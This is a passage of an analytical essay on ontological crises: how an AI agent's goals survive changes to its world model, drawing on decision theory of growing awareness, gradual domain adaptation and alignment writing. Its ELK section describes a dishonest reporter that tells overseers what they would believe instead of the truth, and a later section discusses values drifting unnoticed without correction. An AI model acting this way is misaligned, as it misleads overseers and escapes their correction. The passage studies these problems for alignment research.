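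The reader's other example, honour, belongs in the second row. Honour covered several things, including reputation, integrity, chastity and a readiness for vengeance, but people who valued it thought it was just one. Someone with an excellent reputation and no integrity may match nothing in the old model, so the old values don't determine how much honour that person has.

Multiple realizability can also belong in the first row, if there is a complete list of the physical states that count as pain. Bridge laws have to work in both directions, but an agent that wants to apply its old values only needs to translate from the new model to the old one, so it can map a hundred different brain states to pain. A state that isn't on the list, such as one in an octopus's brain, puts the case in the second row. Incommensurable theories probably belong in the third row. If only observations connect two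 theories, an agent can still compare their predictions, and de Blanc's method requires no other connection.

Pärnpuu's social cases don't fit in the table. De Blanc and Armstrong both hold the old function fixed while the model changes. But when people change their minds about who counts as a person, an agent with a perfect map back to its old model may find values there that nobody holds any more.

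The first row is less clear-cut because Armstrong requires a natural refactoring to be only "approximately" R ∘ q, so even a complete map may allow more than one. If every refactoring must stay within some margin ε of R ∘ q in every environment, two of them can differ by at most 2ε. Even small differences can change what an agent does. Colthurst's staircase and the corrected slope never differ by more than 0.45, yet one makes the agent stop at position 90 and the other takes it to 99. If the match only has to be close on average, two refactorings can differ greatly in rare situations.

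The second and third rows may also look like the same task at different scales. In an early version of Armstrong's formalism, a feature splinters when there is no single natural way to extend q to all the new environments. On that definition, an agent with a splintered feature has to complete a map, while an agent in de Blanc's position has to construct an entire map.

### A lamp in the corridor

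An invented example shows why completing the map may not be enough. Suppose a lamp has always stood at the right end of de Blanc's original four-cell corridor. The agent's goal can be described as standing at the right end or as standing by the lamp, since these are the same place in the old model. That model has four states, one for each position of the agent.

The agent then learns that the lamp can move. Its new model records the positions of both the agent and the lamp, so it has 4 × 4 = 16 states. The four states with the lamp at the right end match the four old states and keep their old values. The other 12 match nothing in the old model. In three of them the agent is at the right end without the lamp, and in another three it is by the lamp but not at the right end. The "right end" and "lamp" readings give different values for these six states. In the remaining six the agent is at neither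 place, and the value is 0 under both readings.

If every state must be worth 0 or 1, there are 2¹² = 4,096 functions that agree with the old goal on the four matching states. Most are as contrived as "grue", but several are simple. The robot might have to be at the right end, by the lamp, at either place, or at both at once. The old model fits a designer who wanted the robot out of the way at the end of the corridor, but it also fits one who gave the robot a solar panel and wanted it to charge by the lamp.

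Whether the agent has a complete map or a partial one depends on what the goal was for, and neither model contains that information. If the agent ignores the lamp's position, each of the 16 states becomes one of the old four, so the map is complete and the goal is the right end. But a designer who wanted the robot to charge would reject this map for states in which the lamp has moved.

de Blanc's method can produce this map without any sign of trouble. Suppose the lamp jumps to a random cell at every step, and the agent can see the ends of the corridor but not the lamp. Let φ drop the lamp's position, and let φ⁻¹ spread each old position evenly over the four places where the lamp might be. Each model then reproduces the other's predictions perfectly, and the total error is zero. Any other pair of maps with zero error must also match the right end with the right end, because the sensor readings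 have to agree. The agent therefore adopts the right end as its goal, and the robot with the solar panel runs out of power.

The measure Armstrong proposed in 2021 doesn't detect the ambiguity either. Suppose all states in each model are equally likely. One relation between the models links each old position to the same position in the new model, wherever the lamp is. Another links the old right end to the four states where the agent is by the lamp, and links each of the other three old positions to all 12 remaining states. The old right end has probability 1/4. The four new states at the right end have a combined probability of 4/16, and so do the four states by the lamp. The probabilities match exactly under either relation, so L(r) is zero for both, even though the two relations give the agent different goals.

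The best reason for counting two problems is that an agent can construct a perfect map between its world models without learning which of two goals its designer had in mind, because it constructs the map by comparing what the models predict. Armstrong's 2016 note is right that both problems involve extending something beyond the cases the agent knows. But better predictions help only with constructing the map, and choosing between the goals requires information about the designer.

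### A corridor without ends

Suppose instead that the corridor turns out to be a ring. Each step to the right then leads to another cell that looks the same, and the agent never sees an end. The agent presumably got its goal before it had walked anywhere, since it would hardly accept this new model if it had already seen an end.

One term in de Blanc's total is D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹), which compares what the agent should sense in each old state with what the new model predicts for that state's translation. In the old right-hand cell, the agent sees the right end with probability 1. Every cell of the ring gives this reading a probability of 0, and so does any mixture of them. The divergence for this cell is therefore 1 · log(1/0), which is infinite. The same happens at the left end. Every pair of maps therefore has an infinite total, so the search can't use the total to choose between them.

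An engineer could remove the infinity by assuming that the sensors are occasionally wrong. The reading "right end" would then have the same small probability in every cell of the ring. The term would become finite, but it would still be the same for every map, so it could not help choose between them.

The other terms don't preserve the goal either. De Blanc's first requirement is that φ depend only on the structure of the two models. Turning the ring by one cell doesn't change its structure, so φ must assign every cell the same mixture of old cells. All the cells then have the same utility, and the agent has no reason to stand in one rather than another.

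Armstrong's definition fails at the same point. A refinement needs at least one new environment for each old one, but nothing on the ring resembles the right end. The definition technically allows someone to number the cells of a large enough ring and pair them with the old ones, but the goal would then depend on where the numbering started.

With the movable lamp, the designer could settle the matter by saying "the lamp". No such answer is available on the ring, so the designer would have to go back to the reason for the goal. If the robot was supposed to keep out of people's way, an alcove anywhere on the ring might do just as well. If it was supposed to guard a door at the right end, it can't do so on the ring because that door doesn't exist.

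## Is splitting old possibilities different from discovering new ones?

An agent that learns its lamp can move has to split its old possibilities into finer ones, while an agent that learns its corridor is a ring has to add a possibility it had never considered. Decision theorists and philosophers study both changes under the name *growing awareness*. Most of their work is about people's beliefs, but the best-known theory also has rules for people's values.

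The usual account of learning doesn't cover growing awareness, in which a person thinks of new possibilities. In that account, a person spreads a total probability of 1 over the possibilities. When evidence rules some out, the person scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1 again, a rule called *conditionalisation*. This rule only removes possibilities, so it can't be used to add a new one.

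Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the two changes with someone deciding whether to go to the cinema. The filmgoer knows that the film will be in French or German and that it will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then it occurs to the filmgoer that the language might be easy or hard to follow. Each of the four possibilities splits in two, and this is a *refinement*. If it occurs to the filmgoer instead that the film might be a drama, the list gains a French drama and a German drama, which are incompatible with all four old possibilities. This is an *expansion*. (Armstrong's "refinement" is broader and includes both.)

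### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed the leading rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (working paper 2010, journal article 2013). In their framework, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If a person discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, including the original four. If the person instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because the new act could have either consequence and each original state splits in two. In this framework, a new consequence expands the set of states and a new act refines it.

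Karni and Vierø take their examples from history. Syphilis was a new consequence of sex for Europeans after the discovery of the New World. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, was a new act with familiar consequences, since people already knew about electricity and explosions. They also consider new links between known acts and known consequences. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever but did not suspect that one could lead to the other. Discovering such a link adds no new states, but it gives positive probability to states that previously had zero probability.

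*Reverse bayesianism* is the rule that awareness can grow without changing the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities. If π is the old probability function and π* the new one, then for any two old states s and s′ that the person thought possible,

π*(s) / π*(s′) = π(s) / π(s′)

After a refinement, the same equation holds with each old state replaced by the set of finer states it has split into.

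Pettigrew (2022) gives an example in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* You think your friend Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. Suppose you then realise that Jan might be a leftist, and you give this new possibility a probability of 1/4. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other three must share the remaining 3/4 in the ratio 3 : 2 : 7, so they get 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16. The rule is called "reverse" because if you later learn that Jan is not a leftist, conditionalisation will take you back to 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12.

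The theory doesn't explain where the 1/4 comes from. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same gap, because it doesn't specify a person's starting probabilities. They also assumed at first that every old state remains possible after a discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) dropped this assumption, so that discovering a new consequence can rule out an old state.

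### What happens to the utilities

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. One of them, *invariant risk preferences*, requires a person to keep their ranking of gambles over the old consequences. Someone who preferred a guaranteed £40 to an even chance of £100 or nothing must still prefer it after learning of some outcome that has nothing to do with money. Another axiom requires the person to keep their ranking of any two acts whose results differ only in the old states. A similar axiom covers refinement.

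Together with the standard axioms of expected utility, these imply that the new utility function extends the old one, so every old consequence keeps its utility on a common scale. The new consequence can have any utility, even one far outside the old range, which de Blanc's translation map would not allow.

Even so, adding a possibility can change your decision. Suppose you are choosing a present for Jan, with these invented utilities. A satire about the rich is worth 10 if Jan is a liberal, 4 if a centrist and 0 if a conservative, while a banker's memoir is worth 4 in each case. With the original probabilities, the satire has an expected utility of about 3.2 and the memoir 4, so you buy the memoir. Now add the possibility that Jan is a leftist, who would love the satire (10) but end the friendship over the memoir. You had never imagined a present doing that, and you value it at −20. The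 satire's expected utility is now about 4.9 and the memoir's −2, so you buy the satire, although every old ratio and every old utility is the same. If a leftist Jan would have been equally pleased with either book, the memoir would still have had the higher expected utility, as the axioms require.

In Karni and Vierø's theory, then, old values survive when states split because an axiom, invariant risk preferences, requires it. The axiom doesn't cover a valued outcome that splits, because it applies only to consequences that are on both the old list and the new one. Steele and Stefánsson describe the consequences in this kind of framework as maximally specific, which means that nothing a person cares about can turn out to have been two things. Yet the filmgoer in their example starts to think about the difficulty of the language because it will affect how enjoyable the film is. Suppose that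 "seeing a French film" was one of the original consequences, with a utility of 6, and that an easy French film now seems worth 8 and a hard one 1. The axiom places no condition on the 8 and the 1. The concept of death changed in this way once surgeons could restart hearts.

### When a new idea should change the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson accept reverse Bayesianism in the limited settings its defenders had in mind, but deny that it is a general requirement of rationality. They object that a new possibility can be evidence about old ones.

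In one of their cases, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are probably having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Suppose you had given an affair a probability of 0.8 and an innocent friendship 0.2, and you now give a party 0.5. The affair falls to 0.4 and friendship rises to 0.6, because friends might well plan a party together. The ratio of affair to friendship has gone from 4 : 1 to 2 : 3, though you have done nothing irrational.

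That was an expansion. One might expect refinement to be safer, since it only draws finer distinctions within possibilities the person already had, but the cinema provides a counterexample there too. Suppose the filmgoer thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely. Once the difficulty of the language comes to mind, the filmgoer reflects that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded and will probably have chosen a film with easy language. The filmgoer also associates easy language with thrillers. If the probability of easy language is 0.8, and a thriller has a probability of 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given hard language, then the probability of a thriller is now

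0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.6, even though the filmgoer has added no new genre and received no new information about the film.

A defender could say that the filmgoer should have worked this out earlier, knowing what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer had never thought of language as something that could make a film simple or difficult, so there was no inference to make. Another defence divides the change into two steps. First awareness grows without changing the ratios, and then the person learns something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a theory in which the two can occur together, with reverse Bayesianism as the special case where the second step rules nothing out. Steele and Stefánsson think the second step would be hard to motivate in their examples, because nothing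 would prompt the change of mind. This seems slightly hasty, since the filmgoer's thought about the owner is a good prompt even if it isn't new evidence. But if any disturbance of the ratios can go into a second step, the rule no longer predicts much about what a person will believe in the end.

They also consider a weaker rule, *Awareness Rigidity*. It says that old probabilities should stay the same on the assumption that the truth lies somewhere among the old possibilities:

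P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

Here P and P⁺ are the probabilities before and after the change, A is any proposition the person could already consider, and T* is the set of new possibilities that corresponds to everything the person used to think possible. The surprise party example satisfies this rule. If you set the party aside, the affair's probability is 0.4 out of the remaining 0.5, or 0.8, as before. In a refinement, however, T* covers everything, so the rule would keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the rule for refinement, and they leave open whether it can fail for expansion.

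### The singer and the coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a different problem, in which reverse Bayesianism gives the new possibility zero probability. In the example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. "The singer is a tenant" also has a probability of 0.5, since as far as you know Bob is the only tenant. Then you realise that there might be another tenant.

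The landlord and "a tenant" had equal probabilities and together still cover every case, so the rule keeps each at 0.5. The landlord and Bob also had equal probabilities, so Bob must have 0.5 too, which leaves the other tenant with zero.

In an earlier version of their work, Steele and Stefánsson suggested applying the rule only to pairs on which the new possibility has no bearing, for example because it is incompatible with both. This solves the problem of the singer, because the landlord and Bob stay equal while the probability of "a tenant" can rise. But Mahtani has a second case with the same form. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps them equal. Any probability for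 Stonehenge then makes tails more likely than heads, which can't be right for a fair coin.

The next table gives sensible answers for the two cases, with 0.2 chosen arbitrarily for the new possibility.

| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not considered |
| The singer, afterwards | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The coin, afterwards | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

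The starting probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both cases, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction could give both answers. She thinks the missing information lies in attitudes the person held unconsciously. You would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant on your first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if you had stayed in the same small flat many times. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so Mahtani attributes the difference to what you were already disposed to believe. Conditionalisation may then be enough, because your beliefs already covered the possibility before you consciously considered it. She doesn't try to extend this account to radically new concepts, so it would be of little use to a classical physicist meeting quantum theory for the first time.

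Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead divides the change into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities, then extends their beliefs to it. Roussos argues that the first stage needs a theory before anyone can state a rule for the second. Mahtani's cases fit this diagnosis well. It is natural to match the old possibility "Bob, the tenant" with Bob alone in the singer case, and the old "tails, with a lion" with tails of either design in the coin case. Once the person has chosen a match, keeping the ratios gives the sensible answer in both cases. The remaining difficulty is how to choose the match. An agent in an ontological crisis has a similar problem, since it has to find a map between its models before it can use its old utilities.

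### Would you have started from the same place?

Pettigrew's own counterexample relies on neither evidence nor a trick of matching. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of 1/3 each. You then learn that there are two sorts of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give all four positions 1/4, because that is what you would have done if you had known about them from the start. You would then consider Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative. Pettigrew rejects the objection that the two sorts of liberal are only subcategories and should share the original third, because you can't tell from the levels in a political classification how many people hold each view.

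He then extends six standard arguments for conditionalisation to growing awareness. The arguments all support the same rule for learning evidence, but they support three different rules for growing awareness, ranging from no constraint to one he finds implausibly strict. He explains this by saying that old probabilities bind people only while they still see the world through them. A new possibility can make someone step back and notice that they would have started with different probabilities had they known of it. The effect is usually local. Hearing about leftists, for example, may change your opinions about Jan but would hardly change your estimate of the number of white rhinos.

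Pettigrew agrees with Steele and Stefánsson that reason puts few limits on how people respond when their awareness actually grows. In a later talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argued that the limits are surprisingly strict for people who predict that their awareness will grow and form expectations about how they will respond.

These objections all concern probabilities, but Pettigrew's reason for abandoning an old probability would also apply to a utility that someone assigned while unaware of half the options. The assumption of invariant risk preferences rules out revising the utility for that reason.

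### A difference in kind, or in description?

Steele and Stefánsson think refinement and expansion are different, and they define the difference by the length of a possibility, the number of basic facts that hold in it. "French and thriller" has a length of two. The refinement turns it into "French, thriller and easy", which has a length of three, while "French and drama" still has a length of two.

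Pettigrew's work suggests a practical difference as well. The person above who gives "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" 1/3 each will pay £1 for a bet that pays £3 if Jan is a liberal, and £1 each for matching bets on centrist and conservative. Together the three bets break even if Jan is any of these and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist, so they can lose money but never make any. Anyone who learns about leftists and sees this has a reason to change their probabilities. Learning that there are two sorts of liberal gives no such reason, because the old possibilities still cover every case.

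The opposite view is that any expansion becomes a refinement under another description. Mahtani's example of the singer suggests this. The possibility that the singer is the other tenant splits "a tenant" but adds to the list "the landlord or Bob", and nothing about the flat makes either description the right one.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, generalizes the argument. Someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. On the orthodox Bayesian view, anyone with a probability for "a novel or poems" must also have one for "neither", which includes short stories. Discovering short stories therefore refines "neither", although it looks like an expansion. On this view, all growth in awareness is refinement, which means learning to tell apart possibilities that one used to lump together.

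Philosophers call "none of the above" a *catch-all*. De Canson points out that giving it a sensible probability can be easy, though many philosophers have thought it impossible. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that nobody has yet proposed the true one. Logic also doesn't determine which possibilities are catch-alls. "Not experimental" is a catch-all for someone who starts from "experimental", but the same books could be called "conventional".

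Steele and Stefánsson had already considered catch-alls and found them doubtful. They argue that to understand "everything else", a person needs some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which someone with limited awareness lacks. People may well think "or something else", but it isn't obvious that they must do so to be rational. Steele and Stefánsson also admit that their own distinction depends on language, since it depends on which propositions a person treats as basic. They don't regard this as a flaw, because they aim to describe how things look to that person.

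De Canson's redescription is hard to fault for probabilities, at least if you accept the orthodox framework, but it helps less with values. Suppose you had allowed from the start that Jan might be "something else". To choose a present, you would also have needed a utility for giving the memoir to a person of unknown politics, and you might have set it at 4, as in the other cases. On de Canson's description, discovering leftists splits a possibility that already had a utility, while on Steele and Stefánsson's it adds one that had none. But you chose the 4 before you had considered that a book could end the friendship, so it is no better a guide to what that loss is worth than having no utility at all.

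## Can a large change of model be handled as a series of small ones?

If every discovery refines some older possibility, as de Canson argues, then even replacing a whole world model might be a long series of refinements. An agent that kept its values through each small change would then keep them through the large one.

Small steps have two advantages. Each new model stays close to the previous one, so the agent can usually tell which old state a new state resembles. And if the agent has to ask people what they want, they can understand the question. The programmers who wanted diamonds in 1900 could hardly have ranked the wave functions of quantum physics, but they could have decided whether a slightly heavier carbon atom still counted as carbon.

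A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 typology gave another reason for hope. Agents constantly have to extend their values to unfamiliar cases, and an ontological crisis is only one such case. The commenter thought that an agent that does this successfully before a crisis will very probably continue to do so. A speaker in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* is optimistic for a related reason. The speaker thinks the most efficient way for an AI to become capable is to learn practically all human concepts and then correct them by finding more coherent explanations. The AI's concepts would then develop from ours through a series of corrections, which would make it much easier to give the AI good values.

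Armstrong also recommends studying single steps. In his 2020 post he complained that most theoretical work compares an agent's model with an ideal one, such as AIXI's set of all possible programs. He thought it more useful to compare an imperfect model with the imperfect model that replaces it. People recognise moral improvements, and extend their moral rules of thumb when a new case doesn't fit, even though nobody has an ideal morality that a programmer could write down.

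An ideal can also require more than an agent needs. A sorting robot only has to deal with the odd objects it actually meets, and even fewer if people remove most of them beforehand. An ideal may also be too narrow. If physics turned out to allow time travel, an "ideal" set of hypotheses that excluded it would be useless, whereas an agent that knew how to move from one imperfect model to another might still cope.

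These are good reasons to study single steps, but they don't show that an agent which handles every step well will end up with the right goal.

### Red things that are always cubes

In another of Armstrong's examples, every red object in training is a cube and every blue object is an egg. The robot's first model records only colour, and its reward is the number of red objects. Later the robot works in a wider world where colour and shape vary independently, and its model records both.

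Suppose the robot enters the wider world first, still recording only colour. The only natural refactoring, or simple extension of the old reward, is to keep counting red objects. The robot then starts to record shape as well. Every situation in its latest model matches one that already has a value in the colour-only model, so the robot still counts red objects and has not had to choose between extensions at either step.

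Now suppose the robot goes directly from the training model to a model of the wider world with both features. "Count the red objects" and "count the cubes" fit the training equally well and are equally simple. A red egg is worth 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so the reward has splintered.

The training and the final model are the same for both robots, but the one that took two steps is certain about red eggs, while the one that took a single step knows it needs to ask. The two-step robot is certain only because it recorded colour before shape. If its first sensor had detected shape instead, the same two steps would have left it counting cubes. Nobody reviewed this choice, because the robot never had two natural goals to choose between.

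Refactorings can be chained. If each reward function agrees with the previous one wherever the two models overlap, then the last agrees with the first on everything that matches the training. So besides checking that its current goal fits the training, the robot has to check whether some other simple goal fits just as well, because "count the red objects" passes the first check.

Armstrong therefore advises comparing each new model directly with the model of the training environment, rather than with the latest refactoring. This can reveal ambiguities that nobody thought of during training. For example, the robot might later learn to detect metals and find that every rube in training contained palladium, while many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. The comparison shows that the reward could have been for palladium all along. But the robot can make this comparison only if somebody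 has kept the training objects, or good records of them.

The robot should also keep any later corrections. Someone who saw it count a red egg might have told it that eggs don't count. A check that used only the training data would reopen a question that this person had already answered.

Following this advice loses part of the advantage of small steps, because the robot has to compare its fiftieth model with its first, and the two may look nothing alike. It could compare them by linking the 49 maps between neighbouring models, which works perfectly if every map is exact.

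### How translation errors build up

De Blanc's corridor maps are inexact, and each round trip between the two models loses some information. He translates a utility function only once, but his numbers can illustrate what repeated translation might do.

Suppose the agent's goal is to stand in old cell 2, which has a utility of 1. The agent translates this goal into the five-cell model, then back into the four-cell model, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the utilities by the same matrix, which is the product of the two maps (with the misprinted entry corrected). The last column shows the results for a different goal, standing at the right end.

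| Round trips | Goal of cell 2: utility of cell 2 | Goal of cell 2: utility of cell 3 | Goal of right end: utility of right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1 |

After five trips the agent still prefers cell 2 to cell 3, but only by 0.17. If a move lowers utility by 0.2, an agent in cell 3 that would have moved to cell 2 before the trips now stays put. After ten trips it hardly distinguishes the two cells. The other goal is unchanged, because the agent can see the right end in both models. So the damage depends on both the number of translations and how clearly the agent can identify what it values in each model.

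A real agent would keep moving to new models instead of alternating between two, and its errors could be larger or smaller than these. It could avoid this loss by keeping its original utility function and translating that afresh each time, but then it would again have to handle the whole change from the original model in one step.

In the 2011 discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a commenter asked whether an AI that used the Kullback–Leibler divergence would behave "non-monotonically" as it changed ontologies, since the divergence is not symmetrical. The order in which the agent adopts the models doesn't matter here, because de Blanc's total counts translation errors in both directions and stays the same when the old and new models are swapped along with their maps. But returning to an old model can still change the agent's values,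 since the second map doesn't fully undo the first.

### Evidence from training in stages

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar question experimentally. In *gradual domain adaptation*, a classifier learns from labelled examples of one kind and must then handle a very different kind, using unlabelled examples from in between. It might start with labelled photographs from 1900 and work through unlabelled ones from later decades to the present. In the basic method, *self-training*, the classifier labels each new batch and then trains on those labels.

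Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved that the stages allow some control over the error, whereas a classifier that jumps straight to the final kind can get every example wrong. But their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of stages T grows. If the original error is α₀, the final error is at most

exp(cT) · α₀

for some constant c. They also constructed a case in which the error really does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If each stage doubled the error, a classifier that started with 1% of its answers wrong would have 32% wrong after five stages. An error of zero can stay at zero if the classes are cleanly separable and the data unlimited, much as the right end of the corridor survives every translation.

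*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) noted that the earlier theory predicted worse results with more stages, while experimenters had found that a fairly large number helped. One such experiment, in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021), used distorted images and kept the total amount of training fixed. Smaller steps improved accuracy up to a point, after which ordinary self-training rapidly got worse. Errors may have accumulated, but each stage also received less training, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

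*Pave Your Own Path* (2025) expresses the trade-off as a bound on the final error. In a simple case it has the form

final error ≤ starting error + aT + bd²/T

where d is the distance between the first and last kinds of data, and a and b are constants. The term aT covers error that builds up through repeated training, and bd²/T covers error from the gaps between stages. Take invented values of 0.01 for a and 0.25 for bd². One step then adds up to 0.26 to the error, five steps add up to 0.10, and 25 steps add up to 0.26 again. If the distance doubles, bd² rises to 1, and the best choice is ten steps, which add up to 0.20. Dividing a change into steps lowers the bound, but a change twice as large still adds twice as much.

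*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that direct adaptation did worse than gradual adaptation on every dataset. Accuracy rose with the number of intermediate stages and then levelled off.

These results favour small steps, at least for classifiers. But *Pave Your Own Path* spaces its stages evenly along the shortest path between two known endpoints, and an agent making discoveries doesn't know where it will end up. The researchers could also compare the final labels with correct answers, which may not exist for a goal that has splintered.

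Abram Demski's *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives another reason to keep the gaps small. It discusses training a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one. The strong model often does better than its teacher. Demski compares the strong model to a student with a textbook full of typos, who considers only grammatical sentences and so cannot learn the errors. But a sufficiently strong student could learn the errors too, so the method should fail once the gap between the two models is wide enough.

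Demski would like a way to learn from a model that one knows to be wrong, as students do when they first picture electrons circling an atom like planets. The proposal is to treat the simpler model's output as weak evidence. Each example might double the odds of a claim instead of making it certain, with a limit on the total effect. (Without a limit, ten doublings would multiply the odds by 1,024.)

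The robot that recorded colour first could have used such a rule. Suppose it considered "red" and "cube" equally likely once it knew about shape, and its colour-only model could at most double the odds of "red". It would still have given "cube" a probability of at least one third, so it would have had a reason to ask. Demski thinks progress here would be progress on ontological crises, but doesn't expect the proposal itself to help a model generalise to very different situations.

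### When there is no halfway model

Handling a large change of model as a series of small ones also requires intermediate models between the old one and the new one. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems honest and safe, examined the assumption that such models exist in *ELK prize results* (2022), its report on a competition. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to report what it knows.

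In the competition's main example, a camera films a diamond, and a thief may fake what the camera shows. An AI called the *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show, and a second system, the *reporter*, answers questions about what is really happening. An honest reporter translates the predictor's model into human terms. A dishonest one answers with what a person watching the camera would believe, so it agrees with the honest reporter whenever that person is right.

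Some entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and choosing each reporter to differ as little as possible from the previous one. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. Switching later to imitating people would always add some minimum amount of complexity, so if the steps were small enough, updating the honest reporter would be easier every time.

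The Center's counterexample is a predictor with two fundamentally different methods. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a predictor could follow every cell, or it could follow *gliders*, patterns that travel across the grid. It could change methods gradually by averaging the two sets of predictions and slowly giving more weight to the gliders. But the reporter needs a complete new translation as soon as the gliders have any weight, and if imitating people is simpler, training will favour imitation for that part of the model.

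The predictor might contain its own translator between gliders and cells, which the reporter could then build on. The Center replied that a predictor might gain more by improving the glider method until it replaced the cell method. This is a worst-case argument. The Center wanted a method that could not fail, so it would reject a proposal over one conceivable failure, however unlikely in practice.

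Only some changes of theory in the history of science can be divided into small steps. Einstein's rule for combining speeds diverges smoothly from the classical one as the speeds increase. A doctor could gradually lose confidence in witches as the cause of disease and gain confidence in bacteria, but no theory lies halfway between the two.

### Would the agent notice?

AIXI would treat its own move from classical to quantum physics as one more change of probabilities, so it would not notice the move. Armstrong adds that we can always describe a discovery this way in retrospect if we suppose that the agent had the right hypotheses from the start. Such a description leaves out the hard part, which is recognising that a feature is missing and deciding what to do about it.

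AIXI does not need to notice when its model changes, because its goal refers only to its reward signal. The danger is to an agent whose goal is defined in terms of things in its model.

A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post suggested that people have a natural warning system. They tend to feel surprised or confused when their model needs to change, and torn when their values splinter. We would want a human assistant who felt this way to be careful and ask for help, so the commenter proposed giving AIs a similar response.

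That might work for a sudden change, but it would not have helped the robot that counted red objects, because each small step left it with a single natural goal, so it never had to choose between goals. The corridor has the same problem. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a round trip moves more than 20% of a middle cell's weight elsewhere. Each trip moves only about 15%, so the alarm never sounds, although five trips together move more than 40%. An alarm that measured the change since the beginning would sound on the second trip. This is another reason to follow Armstrong's advice and compare each new model with the original.

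### Who corrects the values along the way?

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes considers an AI that repeatedly generates ideas, keeps those that make sense and builds on them. Each round can change its ontology and give it options nobody foresaw. Byrnes compares this with human history. He imagines a designer, Ev, who gave people their basic drives 100,000 years ago so that they would pass on their genes, and who comes back today. Human brains are much the same, but she finds people using contraception and exploring video games instead of the countryside. The total change would astonish her, even though most generations presumably lived much as their parents had.

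Other writers have replied that Ev should be fairly satisfied, since people still have children and haven't died out. Byrnes answers that she is fictional, so nobody can say what would please her. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that an AI's designers might be too.

He also sets out an argument by Yudkowsky that helps explain why values might drift while knowledge improves. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which give the agent a reason to correct it, but a value that has drifted from what the designers wanted need not cause any such failures. Scientists can therefore recover from a mistaken change to their theories, but an agent may carry a mistaken change in its values into every later model.

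People could supply the missing correction by saying what they want after each discovery. Byrnes thinks many optimists expect this because people already use AI this way, with a human judging the results. But he expects that developers will eventually build AIs that make a long series of discoveries without waiting for anyone's judgement. A goal the designers had fixed in advance would then have to survive "wave after wave of ontological crises" without correction.

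A commenter objected that AI will probably improve gradually. If each new model is only 10% more capable than the last, the methods that kept the last one safe will probably work again, and developers can fix whatever they missed. Byrnes replied that human progress was different, because people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same brains. Developers can test each AI model before they release the next, but no outside designer examined humans along the way. An AI that learned as humans did could go through many small changes of ontology between inspections.

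The commenter accepted that such learning would be a real and frightening change, but still expected some warning. Byrnes would also bet that the transition would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he expects developers to waste that time.

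## When do old values settle a new case, and when must someone choose?

Nobody can correct an agent's values unless some ways of extending them are better than others. In physics, the right extension often seems obvious. Few people would deny that a diamond is still a diamond after the discovery of quarks. It is less obvious that our present idea of happiness already determines whether each strange mind somebody might build would count as happy. If ontological crises always had a right answer and splintered goals never did, that would be a strong reason to treat them as two problems.

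### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky holds that new theories of what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this with the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for what people have always seen. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise and set.

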